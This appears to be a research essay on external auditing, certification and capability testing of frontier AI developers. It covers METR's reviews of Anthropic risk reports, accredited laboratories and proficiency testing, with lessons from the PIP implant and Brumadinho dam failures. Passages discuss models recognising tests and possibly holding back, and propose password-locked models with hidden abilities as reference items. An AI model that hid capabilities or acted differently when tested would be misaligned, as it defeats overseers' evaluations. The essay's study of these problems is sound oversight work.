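METR reached a similar verdict on a different question in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm is low because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Further claims cover the safeguards that would limit the damage.

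Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

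The review shows how much can depend on a judgement of capability, although it was not about a capability threshold. If the models could do more than they showed in tests, Jurkovic and colleagues would lose their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

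AI models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem for validity. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, the model's internal state suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. The audit tested behaviour rather than capability, but a model that recognises a capability test could also hold back. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic measures this awareness, but not how much a score should be adjusted to allow for it.

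### A disputed threshold

In November, METR reviewed a judgement that did concern a threshold. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than, for example, growth in computing power.

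The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

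METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, goes further and argues that Anthropic now appears to have crossed the acceleration threshold. Anthropic wrote in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

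An auditor could check that Anthropic had calculated its estimate correctly and that the right people had approved the report, but the dispute is about how to interpret the estimate. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast, whereas the threshold concerns capabilities overall. Someone has to decide whether progress on well-specified tasks is a good guide to progress on vaguer ones, and whether an uncertain estimate of 1.97 should count as two. Anthropic could follow every step of a certified procedure and still get either decision wrong.

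I would treat an estimate so close to the line as a reason for caution, since the threshold is meant to give early warning.

### The limits of substantive review

Outside experts can also run out of sufficiently hard tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded from the available evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

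Reviewers also often depend on the developer for evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, along with background from METR's earlier work. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself, with ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

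Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

The public still sees much less than the reviewers do. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.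 Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence, much as a certifier's customers have to trust an audit report they will never read.

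## What happened in other industries that relied on certified processes and approved auditors?

Customers who rely on an audit report they never read usually find out whether the audit was done well only after something goes wrong and a court or researcher obtains the evidence. This has happened in several industries that used outside auditors long before AI developers did. The best-known cases are failures, but economists have also found signs that certification does some good.

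### The wrong silicone in a certified factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, and it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV Rheinland had to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants and check periodically that PIP still followed the system. TÜV Rheinland approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also approved the design, after examining a file that named a medical-grade gel from the American manufacturer NuSil.

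By then PIP was filling many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. It chose which implants at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implant removed. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never physically inspected an implant. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a French court eventually convicted its managers of fraud.

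PIP's purchasing records contained a strong clue. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set out the evidence in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (May 2023). PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil gel, which showed that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited in November 2004, and their work included checking the purchasing department.

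Verbruggen and van Leeuwen instead write that PIP falsified invoices to make its gel purchases look normal and that TÜV Rheinland never audited the business records. The court's version is probably more reliable because it draws on the criminal investigation and interviews with the auditors.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds. Its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much of it the year's implants required, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That would be a fair defence if PIP had bought 10% too little of the gel, but it is much weaker when PIP had bought none. The company also argued that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' (a reported rate of around 0.04%). If so, complaints from patients would have given little warning.

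### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive on medical devices required of a notified body. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation.

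National courts then applied the same rule and reached different results. The German court dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland knew or should have known about the problem before she received her implants. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had found the company liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and the Toulon court found it liable again in January 2017 in a case with more than 20,000 claimants. The Aix court changed its position in 2021 and held TÜV Rheinland responsible. An appeal court in Paris also found the company partly liable, and the company's lawyer then objected that a court in Versailles had decided the opposite in January 2021, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

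The Cour de cassation largely settled the French dispute in May 2023. It accepted that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties but overturned the part of the judgment on damages, because the Aix court had held the company responsible for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began. A court in Lyon had to reconsider that part. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* called the decision a step towards compensation for tens of thousands of women.

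*Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings from 2024 that hold the certifier can be liable. The sums for each victim have been modest. In one case, lawyers for the 13 victims reported awards of €7,000 to €37,000, averaging €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

The EU also changed its rules in 2017, with a regulation on medical devices that requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, to take samples of the certified products, and to check that the manufacturer has used enough raw material for the number of products it made. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe that Schmitt had claimed TÜV Rheinland already had these duties under the old directive.

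The court rulings do not bind certifiers of AI management systems, who are not notified bodies, but the raw-material check would also work well in AI audits. The hypothetical developer in the previous section gave its model three attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks, so its computing logs should contain about 600 runs, which an auditor can check without understanding hacking. If the logs contain only 150, either the testers skipped most of the attempts or someone has lost the records.

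But it would help only against missing or invented tests. PIP's managers knew they were using the wrong gel, and a laboratory could have proved it from a single affected implant. A developer that tests its model too weakly may sincerely believe the result. In that case the logs contain all 600 runs, and inspectors would find the same things on an unannounced visit as on an announced one.

### The Brumadinho dam

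In January 2019, a mining waste dam operated by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Some sources count 272 deaths because two victims were pregnant. Four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified that the dam was stable.

Engineers describe the stability of a dam with a *safety factor*, the strength available to hold it in place divided by the strength needed. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing, so safety rules require a higher factor. The result depends on how engineers calculate it and on their assumptions about the material, such as how it behaves when full of water.

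The dispute is about how TÜV SÜD's staff calculated the dam's safety. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports an allegation that they saw the dam missed the required safety factor and, instead of refusing to issue the declaration, switched to new and faulty calculation methods that allowed them to call it safe. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), by a human rights group critical of both companies, also describes documented signs of structural problems before the certification.

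TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. At a 2021 hearing in Munich, its lawyers argued that the probable cause was drilling and blasting on the day of the collapse, for which Vale was responsible (AP, 2021). Even if they are right about the trigger, it still matters whether the dam had the safety margin that the declaration implied, because such a margin is meant to absorb some disturbance.

Nearly eight years later, the main proceedings are still open:

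- In Munich, about 1,400 claimants are seeking 3.2 billion reais (around €600 million) from TÜV SÜD, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). The court held three days of hearings in May 2026 and plans to hear more technical experts and witnesses, the same law firm, which represents claimants, reports in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026).
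- In Brazil, criminal hearings with 17 defendants began on 23 February 2026 and should continue into 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026).
- Munich's public prosecutors expect to finish their own criminal investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Of these cases, Brumadinho most resembles a capability threshold determination. In both, a specialist calculates a number, compares it with a limit and signs a conclusion that other people's safety depends on. If the number falls on the wrong side of the limit, the specialist can reconsider the method.

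Reconsidering a result is sometimes justified. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model solved 104 of the 200 tasks, or 52%, and the policy requires safeguards at 50%. The testers look more closely and find that solutions to 16 of the solved tasks were in the training data. Dropping those tasks lowers the score to 88 out of 184, or 48%. Each step is defensible, and an auditor would find a documented reason for it. But if the first score had been 48%, the testers might never have looked for mistakes. A developer that searches for errors only after unwelcome results will correct only the errors that made its model look dangerous.

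The developer could reduce this problem by setting its exclusion rules before anyone sees a score and reporting the score with and without the excluded tasks. A certifier could check that it did both.

In other respects, Brumadinho is a warning about expert evaluators more than about management certificates, because TÜV SÜD was vouching for the dam itself. If the allegation is true, the engineers understood the calculation well enough to see the problem, and more technical knowledge would not have changed what they signed. Evaluators of frontier models would also have more freedom than dam engineers to choose a convenient method, because engineers can compare their safety factors with a long record of dams that held and dams that failed, while AI has no comparable record for dangerous capabilities.

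### Do certified companies perform better?

The PIP and Brumadinho cases became famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how well certification usually works. Researchers have studied this by comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones. Much of this research concerns the quality management standard ISO 9001 and the wider ISO 9000 family.

Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates declined slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

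Javorcik and Sawada, in *The ISO 9000 Certification*, followed firms in Slovenia from 1987 to 2006. They paired each certified firm with uncertified firms that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, and compared how the two groups changed. Certification raised sales, exports and employment. Profits, productivity and wages also rose after a delay, but the results for productivity and wages were less robust.

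*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* covers all the certified manufacturers on American stock markets between 1987 and 1997. After these manufacturers decided to seek their first certificate, their financial performance improved significantly relative to similar uncertified companies. The size and timing of the improvement depended on which companies they were compared with.

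In these studies, certified companies did better under three research designs in different places, which is evidence that a management certificate has some value. The reason is less clear. A company might improve because it writes down its procedures and corrects its mistakes. Or it might work as before and win more customers because the certificate reassures them, which would fit the rise in Slovenian exports, since foreign buyers can't easily visit a factory. Companies may also seek a certificate when they are already planning to expand. Matching companies on size and past results doesn't rule this out, because a plan to expand may not show up in the accounts yet.

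Some companies also adopt a standard only on paper. They write a manual before the audit, tidy up the records and then return to their old habits. An average across all certified companies includes both these companies and the ones that really changed, so a small average improvement could mean that every company improved a little, or that a few improved a lot and the rest not at all. A customer can't tell from the average whether a particular certified company improved.

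The result on injuries is the most relevant to AI because it concerns safety rather than sales. The slight fall in injury rates is encouraging, but the unchanged cost is less so. One possible explanation is that adopters had fewer minor accidents but about as many severe ones, which account for much of the cost. If the same were true of AI, certified developers would have fewer everyday failures, such as privacy errors, but would not be noticeably better at preventing a catastrophe. This is speculative, and the comparison is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an assessment of risks to people, whereas ISO 9001 is mainly about satisfying customers.

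### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would change what they reported (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

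On paper, the old system had many of the protections found in ISO/IEC 42006 and the general standard for certifiers. The regulator certified the auditors and recertified them every two years. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

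But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years, with four changes:

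- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

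Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules. The table compares the auditors' readings with the backchecks. The figures for all pollutants follow from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: backchecks | New rules: auditors | New rules: backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
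| All pollutants, within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The cluster of audit readings just below the limit suggests that auditors often made up a number that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated compliance by 28.8 percentage points under the old rules and by 5.4 points under the new ones, a reduction of about 80%.

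Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they too reported more pollution under the new rules. Their skills were the same in both cases, so a lack of competence can't explain the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules than in the comparison group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

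Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator seldom closed plants or cut off their electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but it did one or the other over 70% of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from honest audits, and the reductions came from those plants.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped among the plants under the new rules when the bonuses began. The test also lasted only two years, and the backcheckers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. A rough estimate put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but the researchers call these figures far from definitive.

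### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Certifiers of AI management systems have the same conflict of interest, because the developer chooses and pays them. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for third-party audits, and cite certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, as an example. Gujarat's 29% rate of false audits can't be applied directly to AI, because oversight there was weak, auditors charged less than their work should have cost, and a large certifier has more of a reputation to lose. But the experiment shows that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate may not be enough to keep auditors honest.

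A backchecker repeats the auditors' work after they have left, so the auditors have to be careful every time, not just at audits that an assessor witnesses. An accreditation body could similarly send a second team to a sample of certified developers to go through the same test logs and minutes.

Backchecking the capability tests themselves would be harder. Gujarat's backcheckers used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, which was enough because the main problem was false reporting. Repeating a weak capability test in the same way would only reproduce its score, and a bonus for matching the second team's result would then reward the evaluator for making the same mistake.

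Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were working in the two regions, whereas frontier AI has only a few suitable evaluators. If three evaluators were qualified and two of them had recently advised the developer, a random draw could only pick the third. Payment from a central fund would be easier to arrange, because it works even with a single evaluator and any law that licenses evaluators will have to specify who pays them anyway.

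More honest reports would still need to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant's electricity cut off, and most of the plants that faced only mild penalties did not become noticeably cleaner. A critical report on a frontier model would likewise change little if the developer could ignore it without consequences.

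## Could accredited testing or product certification do better?

Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure the pollution themselves, whereas a certifier of AI management systems measures nothing. But accreditation bodies also oversee organisations that directly examine a test item, a claim or a product. Any of these organisations might have helped the hypothetical developer whose model solved 38% of 200 hacking tasks. The developer's policy required extra safeguards at 50%, and an outside team later got the same model to score 57%.

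### What a testing laboratory would attest

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a testing laboratory that designs its own method must validate it by showing evidence that the method suits its intended use. It must also estimate its measurement uncertainty, the range in which the true value probably lies, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. If it declares that an item is within a limit, it must have a rule for taking the uncertainty into account.

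These requirements could have prevented the mistake about the 38%. Chance in the choice of tasks gave that score a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the range ended at 45%. A laboratory that declares a model below the threshold only when the whole range is under 50% would have passed this one. But laboratories have to consider every significant source of uncertainty, and elicitation is surely one. Suppose the laboratory knows from similar models that better tools and extra training can raise a score by as much as 20 points. The top of the range then rises to about 65%, and the laboratory would have to call the result inconclusive, which would have been correct.

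A developer could get around this by asking the laboratory only to measure the model's score under the developer's own procedure, with three attempts at each task. The laboratory would accurately report 38% for that procedure, perhaps with the accreditation body's mark on the report, and the developer would draw its own conclusion about the threshold.

### Confirming the claim or certifying the model

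A threshold determination is a claim, so ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for validation and verification bodies, seems to fit best. These bodies already check companies' statements about their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI developer might claim that its model was below the threshold on 1 June, and an outside body would examine the evidence and confirm the claim or refuse to. This would be verification, because the claim is about an existing result. If the developer claimed that the model would stay below the threshold for six months while users built better tools for it, the body could only validate the claim as plausible. A decision to release a model depends on both claims.

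A verifier would look at the developer's whole chain of reasoning, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. Accreditation would add an outside check on the verifier's competence and impartiality. But ISO/IEC 17029 is a general standard, and each field needs a programme that sets out what evidence a verifier must collect and how confident it must be. No such programme appears to exist for dangerous capabilities. Without one, a verifier could confirm the 38% simply because the developer's file gives a reason for every step.

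Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 would end in a decision about the model itself. The certifier would work from a scheme that lists the requirements, the tests and the checks after certification. ISO/IEC allow an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to form part of such a scheme. ISO/IEC 17030 also applies if the product is to carry a mark. For a frontier model, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover version control and the reporting of changes, an accredited laboratory could supply the measurements, and the product certifier could decide whether to certify the model. This would be a sensible use of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because nobody would rely on it for the measurements.

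The scheme would need a precise definition of the product. A model can do more with better tools, and a developer can change its safeguards without changing the model. A certificate for a model with a filter against hacking requests would not show how the same model behaves without the filter. The scheme would therefore have to specify which changes end the certificate and which need a new test. It would also need requirements that a laboratory can check, such as "scores below 50% on these tasks, under this procedure". A laboratory could not check "cannot help with a serious attack" unless someone first worked out which tests would show it.

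### How proficiency testing works

All three approaches depend on somebody measuring the model well. In many fields, laboratories demonstrate that they can measure something through *proficiency testing*. An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories, for example portions of a water sample with a known amount of lead. They measure it without knowing the answer, and the organiser scores each result. One common score is:

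E_n = (x − X) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here x is the laboratory's result and X is the reference value. U_lab and U_ref are their uncertainties, typically set at about 95% confidence, according to LabRulez's *Understanding PT performance assessment*. A laboratory passes if its score is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the organiser sends out a model and a set of tasks, with a reference value of 0.55 ± 0.06 for the share that the model can solve. A laboratory reports 0.42 ± 0.08. Its score is:

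E_n = (0.42 − 0.55) / √(0.08² + 0.06²) = −0.13 / 0.10 = −1.3

The laboratory fails because the absolute value of its score exceeds 1. It may have measured badly, understated its uncertainty, or both. The minus sign shows that its result was too low, which is more worrying than a result that is too high when the capability being measured is dangerous.

If the same laboratory had reported 0.42 ± 0.15, its score would have been about −0.8 and it would have passed. A test with only 41 tasks would give about that much uncertainty from chance alone, so a laboratory could pass because its test was too small to show much. An organiser can prevent this with a *z score*, which divides the difference by a spread that the organiser sets and ignores the laboratory's own uncertainty. With a spread of 0.05, the laboratory's z score is −2.6. By the usual convention, a z score of up to 2 in either direction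 is acceptable, 3 or more is unacceptable, and anything in between is a warning.

### Where a reference value could come from

A chemist can make a reference sample by dissolving a weighed amount of lead in pure water, but nobody can give a model a known amount of hacking ability in the same way. However, ISO 13528, the standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, offers several ways to set a reference value, and most have some equivalent in AI. ISO (2022) lists formulation (making an item with a known value), certified reference materials and the results of one laboratory. The edition from DIN, the German standards body, also lists consensus values.

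The equivalent of formulation would be a model with a planted limit. The organiser could take a model that solves 55% of the tasks and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The laboratories would have to bring out the hidden ability without the password, and the organiser would know how much there was to find. This would test elicitation directly. But a planted limit may be easier or harder to remove than whatever holds back an ordinary model, so success would be only indirect evidence that a laboratory could bring out an ordinary model's full ability.

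An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could serve as a reference material. It stays the same for years, and an organiser could spend months establishing what it can do. But open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, and a laboratory may measure a weak model accurately without knowing how to get the most out of a strong one.

The results of one respected laboratory are easier to obtain. The obvious candidates are government institutes such as the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, access that few private evaluators could expect. But other participants would have to trust the institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, by then renamed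 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Consensus is the most misleading choice for dangerous capabilities. Suppose four laboratories report 38%, 39%, 40% and 41%, and a fifth uses better tools and gets 57%. The median is 40%. If the fifth result has an uncertainty of 7 points and the median one of 3, the fifth laboratory's score is:

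E_n = (57 − 40) / √(7² + 3²) ≈ 2.2

The only laboratory that elicited the model well would fail, and the other four would pass. Errors in chemistry can go in either direction, so an average tends to cancel them, but weak elicitation always pushes the result down. A better reference would be the highest result that others can confirm. This is practical for hacking, because anyone with the right software can run an attack and see whether it works. Laboratories that fell far short of the reference would fail, and one that beat it would set a new reference.

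### Accredited laboratories and testers so far

Some laboratories with "AI" in their names are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, but their names don't reliably show what they are accredited to test. NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) describes a Polish facility whose accreditation covers the security of internet-connected consumer devices. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025) covers the laboratories of an institute for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, but it refers to a separate document for the list of tests. Anyone hiring either laboratory to test a model should first read its scope of accreditation.

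In a neighbouring field, France's Cofrac has accredited CLR Labs to evaluate digital identity, biometrics and cybersecurity, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. Face recognition often uses AI, but its testers have an advantage over testers of dangerous capabilities because they know whether two photographs show the same person and can therefore count the system's mistakes.

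In the United States, ANAB accredited a laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA in June 2026. The accreditation is as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020, not as a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). The lab evaluates physical AI, such as robots, against safety requirements. Its clients build their systems with NVIDIA's own Halos technology, so it is a poor model for independent testing of frontier developers.

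The US government has mostly tested AI itself instead of accrediting others to do so. In July, NIST opened a programme that tests voluntarily submitted models in a closed environment, on data they have not seen. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the programme's first subjects as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, which have little to do with cyberattacks. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the framework requires anything like validated methods or stated uncertainty.

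Even an established accreditation programme can run short of people. In March 2026, NIST's laboratory accreditation programme stopped taking new applications from laboratories that test cryptography and security. NIST said in *Pause in Acceptance of Accreditation Applications for NVLAP CST LAP* (2026) that it lacked the resources to assess applicants in time, and gave no date for reopening. Cryptographic testing has far more settled methods than frontier AI testing, and probably more qualified assessors.

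Singapore has gone furthest in accrediting firms specifically as AI testers. On 14 October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, named the first five firms in its programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the firms went through technical, operational and financial evaluations. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) explains that the foundation recognises each firm for specific testing skills, not for every type of AI system.

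The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* checks a firm's technical claims against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation says that a firm's assessment of a system covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time, excludes later changes to the system, and does not guarantee that the system is safe.

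This is useful for a bank that wants someone to test its chatbot, but would be less useful for a threshold determination. The published criteria don't mention ISO/IEC 17025, proficiency testing or dangerous capabilities. The foundation also partly promotes the firms it accredits, by offering them introductions to potential customers. Still, yearly renewal suits AI better than the five years that ISO/IEC 17011 allows, and a scope limited to particular skills gives buyers the information they need.

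Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The standard would give laboratories a common method for which they could seek accreditation.

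### When several evaluators tested the same model

The nearest thing to proficiency testing in frontier AI is the joint testing done by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a ten-member network of government institutes that began in November 2024. It has published three joint exercises. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. They used two software platforms and recorded choices such as how random the model's answers could be. The network wanted to learn how to test jointly more than to produce new results.

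In the second exercise, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a study of whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). UK AISI later concluded from the earlier exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect the outcome.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of "capture the flag" tasks, Intercode and Cybench. They began from a common set-up, then each varied different settings. Singapore led the other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in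 which people and AI judges both rated what the agents did.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Set of tasks | Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode but 10.5% of Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% from the lowest setting to the highest |
| Limit on how much text the agent could process, doubled | Almost no gain for Model E on Cybench |
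| Ten attempts at each Intercode task | Models E and F each had mixed results, with both successes and failures, on about half the tasks (49% and 57%) |
| Faults in the test environment | Signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's |
| AI judge instead of a human, in the fraud and leak tests | They disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language |

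Some of the faults were simple mistakes. The instructions for one task said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Accreditation would help with errors like this, because an ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory that validated its method properly should catch them.

When the institutes analysed all the settings together, changing the prompts or removing one tool had no significant effect on success. Competent laboratories that use the same tasks may therefore get fairly similar results. But none of the variations involved extra training, and the models were not the strongest available, so the exercise is weak evidence about how far a determined team could raise a frontier model's score.

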